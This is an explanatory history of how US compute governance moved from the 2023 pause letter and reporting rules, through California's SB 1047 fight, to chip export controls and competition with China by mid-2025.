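# How the Compute Governance Debate Shifted from Pause Proposals to National Competition, 2023–2025

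## 2023: from the pause letter to a reporting requirement

Compute governance means using control over "compute", the computing power that trains and runs AI systems, to shape how artificial intelligence develops. A government can restrict who buys the chips, require developers to report large training runs, or limit the size of a run.

People have wanted such control for different reasons. The slowdown argument was that policy should pause or cap frontier models, the most capable general AI models of their time, because they were advancing faster than anyone could make them safe. The visibility argument was that governments should know who trains the largest models and how the developers test them, whether or not governments ever impose limits. Those who made the competition argument wanted policy to keep their own country ahead of its rivals, which in Washington meant ahead of China. The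 slowdown argument got the most headlines in the spring of 2023, but by July 2025 United States policy followed the competition argument. All three arguments rely on much the same policy tools, so the shift was partly in what people wanted those tools to do.

### Why compute is a lever

The size of a training run is the total number of floating-point operations, or FLOP, it takes from start to finish. One FLOP is a single arithmetic step, such as multiplying two numbers, and a chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second. In 2023, Amazon announced a machine with 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Each chip can do about 10^15 FLOP per second, and a training run might get 40 per cent of that in practice. Three months of training on the whole machine would then come to roughly 6 × 10^25 FLOP. Numbers of that size appear in every law and proposal below.

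Chips are easier to regulate than the other ingredients of AI. Anyone can copy data and algorithms for almost nothing once someone publishes or steals them, whereas a chip is a physical object that only one customer can use at a time. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024), published in February 2024 by nineteen researchers, several of them at OpenAI, is the fullest statement of this case and bases it on four properties. Large training runs are detectable because they need thousands of specialised chips in buildings that can draw as much power as tens of thousands of homes. Compute is excludable, meaning that whoever holds the chips can cut a user off. It is also easy to count, and very few firms make it. Nvidia had over 90 per cent of the market for data-centre graphics processors, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactured most of the world's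 advanced AI chips, and TSMC relied on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds.

Compute is also a rough indicator of what regulators care about. Sastry and colleagues reported that the compute behind notable AI systems had doubled about every six months since 2010, while the computing power that a dollar buys took two years or more to double. Developers were making up the difference by buying more chips, which limited frontier development to the few who could pay. But compute becomes a less reliable measure as better algorithms get the same ability out of less of it, and a small specialised model can be dangerous without coming near any threshold. Compute use is also hard to verify from outside. A satellite image can reveal a data centre, but somebody has to ask the owner whether the machines inside are training a language model or doing something else.

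Sastry and colleagues grouped the possible uses of compute in governance into visibility, allocation and enforcement. Visibility is knowing who is building what, for instance through compulsory reports from developers and cloud companies or an international registry of chips. Allocation is influencing which systems get built, when and by whom, for instance by subsidising chips for universities or withholding them from a rival. Enforcement is using hardware to ensure compliance with rules, for instance by limiting how chips connect so that nobody can assemble a huge cluster, or by designing them so that several parties must consent before a risky training run can start.

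The paper listed slowing AI down as one of many options under allocation and discussed it cautiously. It considered a yearly quota on AI chip production, which would raise prices, turn powerful chipmakers against the policy and discourage investment in factories that governments might later want. It also considered a "compute reserve", which would buy leading chips at market price and release them faster or slower depending on how well safety work was keeping up. The reserve would avoid some of the quota's damage to investment, but the chips would lose value in storage and the people running it would hold extraordinary power over a technical field. The paper left open whether anyone should have that power. It also noted that if one company or country slowed down alone, others might not follow.

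### Chip controls before the pause

When the pause proposal arrived, the United States government was already using compute to compete with other countries. Six months earlier, in September 2022, President Biden's national security advisor told a technology summit that the old policy of staying a couple of generations ahead of competitors was outdated. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, Sullivan (2022) said of technologies such as advanced chips that "we must maintain as large of a lead as possible". He cited the sanctions imposed on Russia earlier that year as evidence that export controls could wear down an adversary as well as deny it technology.

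Export controls are rules that require a licence to sell certain goods abroad. On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that writes and enforces them, extended them to advanced AI chips bound for China and to the equipment for making such chips. BIS gave mostly military reasons in *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), stating that China was using these technologies to build advanced weapons, speed up military decisions and commit human rights abuses. It revealed a wider aim at a public briefing on 13 October, when it connected the rules to Sullivan's remark about the lead, according to Arnold & Porter's *US Government Expands Export Controls* (2022).

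Gregory Allen, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, explained how the controls worked that month in CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*. A seller needed a licence for any chip that performed at least 300 trillion operations a second and had an interconnect (the link through which a chip exchanges data with other chips) of at least 600 gigabytes a second. The interconnect condition exempted the chips in games consoles, which work alone, and covered those that developers connect by the thousand. Officials told sellers to expect refusal, so the licence requirement was in practice a ban. It also applied to foreign chipmakers, since they all depended on American tools. The same package cut China off from chip-design software, chipmaking equipment and the parts for building that equipment. Allen argued that a ban on chips alone would have given Chinese designers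 a captive home market, and that the other measures were there to stop them from exploiting it.

Nvidia got around the interconnect condition by slowing the interconnect on its best chips while leaving their processing speed largely alone, and went on selling to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security dropped the condition a year later. The rules in its *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023) required a licence for any chip that exceeded either the old performance threshold or a new one for "performance density", roughly its processing power for its size. They also required a licence for sales anywhere in the world to a company headquartered in China, which closed the route through foreign subsidiaries.

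Observers already disagreed about how well the export controls were working. In late 2023, Huawei was selling phones with an advanced Chinese-made chip, which some took as a sign that the controls were pushing China towards self-sufficiency. Others, as Sastry and colleagues recount, replied that China had been pursuing self-sufficiency long before the controls began in October 2022. That is true, but the controls could still have made China try harder.

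An American company, meanwhile, could train as large a model as it liked.

### The pause letter

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* in March 2023. The letter is dated 22 March, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, then the most capable model available to the public. It called on every AI lab to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include all the key actors. If the labs would not agree to it quickly, "governments should step in and institute a moratorium". During the pause, labs and outside experts would write shared safety protocols, which independent auditors would check. The protocols were to be strict enough to make any system that followed them "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Other AI research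 could continue.

More than 1,100 people, including Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, had signed the letter by the time Fortune (2023) covered it on 29 March. The count later passed 31,000.

A second request, further down in the letter, got much less attention. The letter asked developers to help policymakers build up AI regulation much faster, with minimum measures that included "oversight and tracking" of highly capable systems and of "large pools of computational capability". This argument for visibility doesn't depend on the pause, since a government could refuse to stop any training run and still want to know where the large clusters are. Seven months later the White House took roughly this approach, though it is hard to show that the letter had much to do with it.

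Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had been writing about the dangers of advanced AI for two decades, thought the letter asked for far too little. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (2023), published in TIME that same week, he proposed shutting down all large clusters and large training runs. He wanted a ceiling on the compute anyone could use to train a system, including governments and militaries. The ceiling would fall over the years as algorithms became more efficient, because a fixed one would permit more capable systems every year. He also wanted governments to track chips and make international agreements to keep training from moving abroad. He went further on enforcement than most people were willing to, and said that states should be prepared to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike.

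Two months later, OpenAI's leaders proposed some of the same mechanisms in support of a milder policy. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), signed by Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, raised the possibility of a collective agreement to limit the growth of frontier capability to a certain rate per year. It also said the world would probably need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, with powers to inspect and audit any project above a threshold of capability or compute, and suggested that tracking compute and energy use might make this workable. Projects below the threshold would need no licences or audits. The yearly limit amounted to a mild slowdown, similar to what people in 2026 would call pacing. OpenAI sold frontier models, so it had obvious reasons to prefer an agreed limit at some unspecified future date to a halt that spring. Still, the Institute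 could cite OpenAI's own words in support of acting immediately. Its letter had answered "That point is now" to an earlier OpenAI statement that the most advanced projects might at some point need to limit the growth of compute.

### Enforcement, China and hype

The letter called for a verifiable pause but did not explain how anyone would verify it, as Fortune pointed out at once. It also did not define "more powerful than GPT-4". The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023), published on 31 March, addressed the definition by stating that most researchers accept total training compute as a good proxy for a system's power, so a pause could apply to training runs above some compute threshold. The FAQs did not specify who would measure compute, or what would happen to a lab that cheated or a country that declined to join.

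People who took the idea seriously had to work out the details themselves, and they turned to controlling chips. In the autumn of 2023, *Pause For Thought*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, summarized a debate among AI safety researchers and advocates. It describes an international ban under which states would police their own companies by monitoring high-performance chips, and would refuse to export those chips to governments that stayed outside. The export refusal resembles the October 2022 policy but serves a different purpose. OpenAI doubted that any of these measures could hold for long, because the cost of building superintelligence was falling and the number of builders was rising. Stopping it would take "something like a global surveillance regime", and even that might fail. This objection is much stronger against a permanent ban than against a short pause among a handful of companies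 that all depend on the same few chip suppliers.

The Future of Life Institute responded to concerns about China by saying that six months was too short for anyone to catch up, and that nobody "wins" by developing a system they may not be able to control. It was probably right about the six months. But the pause was supposed to last while experts wrote protocols strong enough to put safety beyond reasonable doubt and governments built new regulators, and the Institute conceded in the same document that its wider programme would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months". Its argument about catching up therefore held only for a pause too short to finish all of this work. A longer pause would have required either China's agreement or a lead over China large enough to last through the delay, and the need for such a lead is a reason to want export controls.

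Some critics dismissed the letter as hype, saying that human-level AI was a fantasy and that the letter was free advertising for the companies it criticised. The Institute answered that many leading scientists considered such systems achievable and that the labs had made them their stated goal. It allowed that it might be wrong, but argued that the consequences would be profound if it was right. Other critics worried that talk of future catastrophe drew attention away from discrimination, misinformation and the other harms AI was already causing. The Institute replied that both present and future harms deserved work and that it had backed laws against both. That reply is fair but incomplete, because political attention is limited and the headlines were about the pause.

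No major lab paused.

### Executive Order 14110

In 2023, the United States government introduced a reporting requirement. President Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* (2023) on 30 October, thirteen days after BIS tightened the chip controls. Most of the order concerns other matters, such as workers, privacy and civil rights. Section 4.2, which bears on compute, gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring information from two groups.

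The first was companies developing, or intending to develop, what the order calls dual-use foundation models: broadly capable models that could pose a serious risk to security, for example by helping a novice make a biological weapon. These companies had to report

- their current and planned training activities, and how they protect them against sophisticated attackers;
- who owns and holds the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and how they guard them;
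- the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, together with any measures taken in response. Until official testing guidance existed, this included tests for help with biological weapons, for finding and exploiting software flaws, for influencing people or events, and for the ability to self-replicate.

The second group was anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a very large computing cluster. They had to report the cluster's existence, location and computing power.

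Commerce was to write the technical definitions and keep them up to date. Until it did, three thresholds applied. The reporting duty covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same figure that California legislators would use in SB 1047 the following year. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23. The duty also covered clusters housed in one data centre, with network links of over 100 gigabits a second and a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations a second. A cluster at that threshold would take just under twelve days to perform 10^26 operations at full theoretical speed, or about a month at realistic efficiency. It would need between 50,000 and 100,000 H100 chips, depending on the numerical precision, several times as many as the Amazon machine described earlier.

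The 10^26-operation reporting threshold apparently covered no general-purpose model in 2023. *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute*, published in March 2024 by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, noted that no model had yet used that much compute. The European Union had chosen a lower threshold of 10^25 for its AI Act, which covered three or four existing systems, including GPT-4. The usual outside estimate for GPT-4 is about 2 × 10^25, a fifth of the American threshold. The signatories of the March 2023 pause letter had wanted nobody to train anything more powerful than GPT-4, while the White House's October requirement was to report runs about five times its size. The threshold for biological models was lower, and one existing model seemed to exceed it, according to Sastry and colleagues.

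The threshold was deliberately high, to cover the next generation of models. If training compute kept doubling every six months, it would grow fivefold in a little over a year. The duty also extended to planned training, so a company could have to report to the government before any covered model existed. Until then, officials had generally learned of a frontier model when the public did.

But section 4.2 set no caps, required no licences and gave the government no power to stop a training run. A company whose tests produced alarming results could report them and continue training. The section gave the government substantial visibility into companies' training and testing, but it offered those who wanted a slowdown, at most, the tools a later government would need to impose one.

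The competition argument also appears in the order, whose opening paragraphs cite the need for the United States "to lead in this moment" for the sake of security and the economy. Section 4.2 also told Commerce to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models on their machines. The stated concern was malicious hacking, but Sastry and colleagues note that researchers had already suggested this kind of rule because a Chinese company that could not buy the controlled chips could still rent them.

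The President relied on emergency economic powers for the cloud rules and on the Defense Production Act for the reports from American developers. The Act, a Korean War statute, lets the government direct industrial production for national defence and collect information about the industries involved. Republicans in Congress and technology trade groups objected that Congress had written it to secure supplies in an emergency, and that using it to oversee a new civilian technology went around the legislature. Defenders could point to the information-gathering power, which the government had long used to survey defence suppliers. The objection looks weaker against a duty to report than it would against a cap, because the Act plainly allows the government to ask companies questions. But because the duty rested on one president's reading of an old statute, a later president could end it.

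By the end of January 2024, Commerce had begun to carry out the order. It had proposed its rule for cloud companies, and the White House reported that the department had used the Act to compel developers of the most powerful systems to hand over information, including safety test results. In September 2024 BIS proposed a standing reporting rule for developers. Companies would report every quarter on any training run above 10^26 operations that they were conducting or planned to start within six months. The proposal would also raise the networking speed threshold in the cluster definition from 100 to 300 gigabits a second. BIS had finalised neither rule when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

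## 2024: the fight over California's SB 1047

Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, just as the Commerce Department was starting to collect reports under the Biden order. The bill used the federal threshold of 10^26 operations, but beyond reporting, it would have required developers above that threshold to take precautions against catastrophe and barred them from releasing a model that posed too great a risk. Both houses of the legislature passed the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Opponents of the bill used the competition argument, which until then had mostly justified restrictions on China, against a domestic safety law.

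### What the final text required

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered any model whose training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. Someone who fine-tuned a covered model, meaning trained it further on new data, took on the same duties only if they used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million. From 2027 a state agency would update the compute figures every year, but it could not change the dollar figures, which would rise only with inflation.

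The cost test would have mattered more over time. If an H100 chip rents for two or three dollars an hour and runs at 40 per cent efficiency, 10^26 operations cost roughly $140 million to $210 million. Once rental prices fell by about half, a developer could exceed the compute threshold while spending less than $100 million, so the bill would not apply.

The duties concerned "critical harms": mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that killed many people or did at least $500 million of damage, and harm on that scale from a model acting with little human oversight. Before training began, a developer needed protection against theft of the model, the ability to shut it down, and a written safety and security protocol explaining how the developer would test for critical harms and when it would order a shutdown. The shutdown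 duty covered the training run and copies the developer controlled, but not copies other people had downloaded.

Before release, the developer had to test the model, keep detailed records of the tests and take reasonable care over safeguards. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the developer could not release the model and could use it only for training and evaluation.

That prohibition could have held a model back indefinitely. The duties before training could have delayed the start of a run, though probably not by much at a company that already had a safety policy. The Attorney General could also have asked a court for an injunction before any harm occurred. But the bill required no licence and set no limit on the size of a training run. A developer whose model failed its tests could keep it in-house and continue making it more capable. The text mentions a duty of reasonable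 care to avoid "producing" a dangerous model, and an Attorney General might have cited that word to argue that some runs should never start.

Most of the bill's other requirements only made large-scale AI development more visible. Developers would have had to publish a redacted safety protocol, hire an outside auditor every year from 2026, send the Attorney General a signed statement of compliance, and report safety incidents within 72 hours. Operators of large computing clusters, which the bill defined much as the Biden order had, would have had to identify any customer renting enough compute to train a covered model, ask whether the customer intended to train one, and keep the records for seven years. They would also have needed the ability to shut down a customer's training run, although the bill did not say when they should use it.

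The state could fine a developer up to 10 per cent of the cost of the model's training compute for a first violation and up to 30 per cent after that, but only if the violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. If the compute cost $100 million, the maximum fines were $10 million and then $30 million. To decide whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court would consider the quality of its protocol and how it compared with its competitors' protocols.

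### A milder bill and more opposition

The Senate first passed the bill in May by 32 votes to 1, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. That version created a new regulator, the Frontier Model Division. An Assembly committee then added a requirement for outside audits and let the Division revise the definition of a covered model. On 15 August Wiener accepted a much larger set of changes, which Calvin described in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's three sponsors. The amendments abolished the Division and moved its main tasks to an existing agency. They also removed the threat of perjury charges and limited fines to cases of harm or imminent risk. Developers would no longer have to give "reasonable assurance" against catastrophe, only take "reasonable care", the usual standard in negligence law. They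 could also settle the details of their tests during training instead of beforehand. In return, they would have to publish protocols and audit reports that the earlier version required them to file with the state.

The Assembly passed this version 48–16 on 28 August, and the Senate agreed 30–9 the next day, according to the Wikipedia article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Only one senator had voted against the stronger version in May. Lobbying between the two Senate votes probably explains much of the increase in opposition.

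Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had asked for many of the August changes. In a letter of 23 July, Anthropic (2024) argued that nobody yet knew the best way to prevent an AI catastrophe. The company had spent several months writing its own safety policy and still found many ambiguities when it first applied the policy to a product. It argued that a state agency with less experience would probably make worse mistakes and then enforce them. Anthropic wanted the law to make developers publish a safety protocol, leave the contents to them, and hold them liable if a catastrophe happened and a poor protocol had contributed to it. The argument about inexperience is good, but a catastrophe could cost far more than a company is able to pay, and the company would be held liable only after it was too late to prevent the harm.

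Anthropic also wanted to drop the customer checks, which it said duplicated "existing federal requirements". The federal rule was only a proposal and dealt with foreign customers, whereas California's checks covered all customers. The checks stayed in the bill. Anthropic (2024) nevertheless wrote to Newsom on 21 August that the amended bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", though it said it was not certain of this.

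### Who argued from competition

Andreessen Horowitz (2024), a venture capital firm with stakes in nearly 100 AI companies, made the competition argument most bluntly. In its letter of 2 August, the firm warned that Chinese companies were "rapidly catching up" and that this was "the worst time" to burden American ones. It predicted that developers would leave for other states or countries, including China. It also called the thresholds arbitrary and said that three existing models already exceeded 3 × 10^25. But that threshold applied to the compute used to fine-tune a model that was already covered, and the firm had compared it with the total training compute of models such as Llama 3.1. None of the three was known to have reached 10^26.

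The firm had stronger objections to other parts of the bill. It criticized the perjury clause, the vagueness of "reasonable assurance" and a shutdown duty that seemed to include models outside the developer's control, and the final bill fixed all three. No amendment could have resolved the objection about China, because any safety duty imposes costs that a rival might not bear.

OpenAI (2024) wrote to Wiener on 21 August that AI's implications for "U.S. competitiveness and national security" required federal regulation, and that a federal framework would help the country "maintain its competitive advantage against countries like China". The letter devotes far more space to who should regulate than to the effects of the bill's duties. Federal agencies did have more expertise in weapons, but Congress had passed no such framework and Biden's executive order could not stop a model's release.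 In 2023 OpenAI's leaders had proposed international inspections and perhaps an agreed limit on the growth of capability, neither of which was in the state bill the company opposed a year later.

Several California Democrats in Congress also opposed the bill. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, doubted that reliable tests for critical harm existed and expected developers to stop releasing open models, whose weights anyone can download, if they were liable for what others did with them. In her letter (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024), she warned of a "pernicious impact on U.S. competitiveness". Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker, wanted California to lead in AI and called the bill "more harmful than helpful in that pursuit" (Silicon Republic, *Nancy Pelosi latest to oppose California AI safety bill*, 2024). Other opponents argued in a coalition letter published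 by NetChoice (2024), a technology trade group, that the bill should have regulated the misuse of models rather than their development.

In *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024), Wiener also made a national security argument, telling Lofgren that the bill dealt with "very tangible risks to national security and public safety", such as new pathogens and attacks on the electric grid. He pointed out that he had rejected government licensing, which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recommended to the US Senate in 2023. The bill applied to anyone who did business in California, so companies could not avoid it by moving their head offices to Texas.

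Academics were divided. The Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li argued in Fortune that the bill would hurt open models and university research. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, replied in the same magazine that it was a "light touch and measured first step" (Bengio, 2024). He had already written to the state's leaders with Geoffrey Hinton, the law professor Lawrence Lessig and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Their *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024) called the bill "the bare minimum" and said that it was less restrictive than comparable rules in Europe and China. This partly answers the concern about competition with China, since Chinese companies have regulators too. But Chinese rules for public chatbots are largely about political content, and complying with them may slow a developer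 in different ways.

Some people inside the industry also backed the bill. Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024) covered a statement of support whose signatories included Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's work on controlling superhuman AI, and the head of legal at Elon Musk's company xAI. Musk also supported the bill, according to KQED.

### The veto and the case against thresholds

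Newsom (2024) vetoed the bill on 29 September. He did not mention China, and he disagreed with those who thought California had no role in regulating AI's national security implications. He objected mainly that the bill used cost and compute to decide which models to regulate. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might prove "equally or even more dangerous", so the bill could give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system, whether or not anyone was using it in a risky setting.

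Researchers had been arguing about the same issue all year. In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Leonie Koessler and Lennart Heim, a co-author of the February paper on compute governance, defended thresholds. They accepted that compute is an imperfect proxy for risk, but argued that it is useful because regulators can estimate a model's training compute before training starts. They recommended using compute as a first filter to decide which models to test, then using the test results to decide what to do next.

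Sara Hooker, then head of the research lab at the AI company Cohere, thought this overstated the importance of compute. In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), she observed that newer small models often beat much larger old ones, as when Llama 3, with 8 billion parameters, outperformed Falcon, with 180 billion. Better data, further training and letting a model reason longer before it answers can all raise ability without adding much training compute. A fixed threshold would therefore soon misclassify models. Hooker preferred a threshold that was adjusted as the field changed, combined with other measures of risk.

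SB 1047 followed Heim and Koessler's design fairly closely. A model's size would have determined whether its developer had to run tests, while the ban on release would have depended on the danger that remained. The developer of a large but harmless model would have faced some paperwork and an audit, so Newsom's complaint about basic functions seems exaggerated. The yearly updates would also have addressed part of Hooker's objection.

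Newsom was right that the bill ignored small models, and California could have copied the Biden order's lower threshold for biological models. But that gap was a reason to expand the bill, and Newsom also complained that it covered too much. Wiener noted the tension in his office's statement, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, saying that in the veto message the bill "doesn't go far enough, yet goes too far". A law based on how people use AI could address both objections, but it would do little about a model whose weights had been stolen or one that proved dangerous before deployment. DeepSeek's cheap and capable models gave critics of thresholds better evidence a few months later.

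### Competition in Washington

The competition argument was also gaining ground nationally. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, an essay predicting that AI could plausibly do the work of an AI researcher by 2027 and that superintelligence might follow soon after. He expected whoever built it first to gain a decisive military advantage. He therefore argued that the United States should protect its laboratories from Chinese spies, build the huge data centres needed at home or in allied democracies, and eventually bring the work under a government project.

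Aschenbrenner's version was new because it took the danger of losing control seriously. He argued that if the United States had a comfortable lead, it could give up some of that lead to work on safety at the critical moment. A long pause without China's agreement would have required the same lead. The weak point is that leaders in a race seldom feel far enough ahead to stop, and a government that had just built the world's largest clusters to win would be under great pressure to use them.

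The Republican platform, adopted in July, promised to repeal Biden's executive order on AI, which it called "dangerous" and a hindrance to innovation. Biden's National Security Memorandum on AI, which he signed on 24 October, put American leadership first. It directed agencies to protect the chip supply chain and to treat espionage against American AI companies as an intelligence priority. It also made the federal AI Safety Institute the main point of contact for companies that volunteered their models for testing before release. The parties still disagreed about safety testing, but much less about the need for the United States to stay ahead.

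In November the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to artificial general intelligence, which it defined as AI at least as good as people at every mental task. It also called for long-term contracts for AI and data-centre companies and the highest priority rating for their supplies. That rating system is based on the Defense Production Act, which Biden had used a year earlier to collect safety reports.

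Newsom's veto message cites none of the four documents, and two of them came after it. They are better evidence of the direction of federal policy than of why he vetoed the bill.

### What survived

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts on frontier models, and Senator Wiener's office presented his next bill, SB 53, alongside the group's report. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, as Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) reported. This time Anthropic supported the bill outright, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly, though several technology trade groups still opposed it or wanted changes.

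SB 53 keeps the 10^26 threshold and counts later fine-tuning towards it. Its heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, whereas SB 1047 used the cost of the model as its test. These companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and send the state confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally. Any developer above the compute threshold must publish a report when it releases a new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. The law also protects employees who raise concerns and sets fines of up to $1 million per violation. It drops SB 1047's prohibition on dangerous releases, shutdown duty, compulsory audits and customer checks.

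New York also weakened its bill. The version of the RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the ban and brought the law close to California's. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), the law has the same $500 million revenue threshold, requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours, and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

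These laws outlasted a 2025 attempt in Congress to block state regulation of AI, and Illinois has since gone further than either state. Its SB 315, described in Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), requires large frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year. The law follows the same general approach as the other two and also takes effect in January 2027, but the audits begin in 2028, two years later than they would have under SB 1047.

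## January to July 2025: DeepSeek, the revoked order and the AI Action Plan

On 13 January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration published the broadest plan any government had yet adopted for deciding where AI compute could go. Its chip controls had previously applied to China and other countries under US arms embargoes and, since 2023, to parts of the Middle East and Central Asia. The new Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, required a licence to send advanced AI chips anywhere in the world, with exemptions or caps for each country based on how much the US government trusted it. The law firm Steptoe noted in *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls* that the rule also imposed the first export controls on model weights. The Trump administration abandoned the rule four months later.

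### The AI Diffusion Rule

In the preamble to the Diffusion Rule, reprinted in FR Tracker's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), BIS justified the rule by warning that advanced models could help non-experts make weapons of mass destruction and could support cyberattacks and mass surveillance. Biden had ordered companies in 2023 to test for some of the same dangers. BIS meant the rule to keep the most capable models and the largest clusters in the United States and friendly countries.

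The United States and 18 close allies, including Britain, Germany, Japan and Taiwan, could buy chips almost freely. China, Russia and the other arms-embargoed countries remained shut out. All other countries formed a middle group that included India, Israel, Switzerland and 17 of the European Union's 27 members. The table shows the main limits on this group, taken from the regulation's text in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025). The limits are converted into Nvidia H100 chips at the rate used in Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025).

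| Who was buying | Limit |
|---|---|
| One company, without a licence | 1,700 H100s a year |
| One country, 2025 to 2027 | 50,000 H100s, or up to 100,000 after an agreement with Washington |
| One approved data-centre company, in one country | 40,000 H100s in early 2025, rising to 320,000 in 2027 |
| One trusted cloud company based in an allied country or the US | 25% of its AI compute across the whole middle group, and 7% in any one country |

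An ordinary country's allowance for three years was about the size of a single cluster large enough to require reporting under Biden's 2023 order. Purchases by approved companies did not count towards the allowance, but those companies had to meet strict security standards. Approved American companies also had to keep at least half of their AI compute in the United States.

The control on weights exempted open models and covered closed models trained with 10^26 operations or more. The threshold would rise once the best open models took more than that to train. BIS would generally refuse to let companies based outside the favoured group have the covered weights, and approved data-centre companies needed permission to train a covered model outside that group.

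Under the rule, BIS would also have learned much about where the world's chips were. Approved companies would have had to report twice a year how many they had in each facility. Those with approval for a single country would have had to explain how they would check that the chips had stayed there, for instance by timing a signal from a chip to a nearby secure server and back. Since no signal travels faster than light, a quick enough reply proves that the chip is close to the server.

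The rule was allocation on a global scale, as Sastry and colleagues had used the term a year earlier. It set no limit on what American companies could build or train at home, so it did not amount to a slowdown. The Carnegie Endowment article describes the rule as a compromise between keeping control of powerful AI, promoting American exports and using chips as leverage over countries that might otherwise side with China.

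Allies objected mostly to being ranked. The European Commission's *Joint Statement by Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen and Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič* called the EU "an economic opportunity for the US, not a security risk". According to the European Parliament's *US export controls of AI chips* (2025), its members complained that the rule divided the single market. A cloud company might have needed American permission to move its own chips from Germany to Poland. The Polish Institute of International Affairs worried in *U.S. Imposes Export Restrictions on Advanced Integrated Circuits* that large cloud companies would build fewer data centres in countries like Poland. Few of these countries were likely to reach their caps soon, since most data centres hold far fewer than 50,000 such chips. But the rule did not say how they could join the favoured group, so they had reason to think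 the ranking was permanent.

Nvidia had more direct reasons to object. Fortune (2025) reported that it earned more abroad than in the United States and had lobbied against the rule along with Microsoft and Oracle. Finkle (2025), Nvidia's vice president for government affairs, called the rule "unprecedented and misguided" and said it would restrict mainstream computing. The semiconductor industry's trade association warned that American companies would lose markets to competitors. Such losses were more plausible for later years than for 2025. Jeffrey Kessler, Trump's head of BIS, told Congress in June that Huawei would make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, mostly for customers in China.

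On 13 May, two days before companies had to comply, Commerce announced that it would rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) repeated both sets of complaints, that the rule would have burdened companies with new requirements and that it would have damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them "second-tier status". BIS promised a replacement and kept the controls on China. The same day, it warned companies about using Huawei's AI chips and about letting Chinese developers train models on American chips.

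The Carnegie Endowment article, published a few days earlier, had argued for amending the tiers instead of abolishing them. Smugglers had moved to Southeast Asia after the 2023 controls on the Middle East and Central Asia, and the article predicted that they would move again if Washington only restricted the latest hotspots. It proposed moving Israel and Poland into the favoured group, giving India a higher cap within the middle group, and cutting the licence-free allowance from 1,700 chips to about 300, because a buyer could multiply the allowance by setting up shell companies.

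### How the Biden order ended

President Trump revoked Biden's 2023 order on AI on his first day in office, 20 January 2025. He did so through Executive Order 14148, *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (White House, 2025), which revoked 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda, most of them on unrelated subjects. The order lists Biden's AI order in section 2(ggg) and gives no reasons specific to AI.

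Executive Order 14179 followed on 23 January. It set a national policy "to sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" and gave officials 180 days to write an action plan. It also required them to review all actions agencies had taken under Biden's order, and to suspend, revise or rescind any that obstructed the new policy.

Some law-firm summaries and an entry in a policy database run by the OECD (2026) attribute the revocation to the later order, and the OECD entry also dates it to 20 January. The mistake is easy to make because *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025) opens with the statement that "this order revokes certain existing AI policies", although section 5 refers to Biden's order as already revoked.
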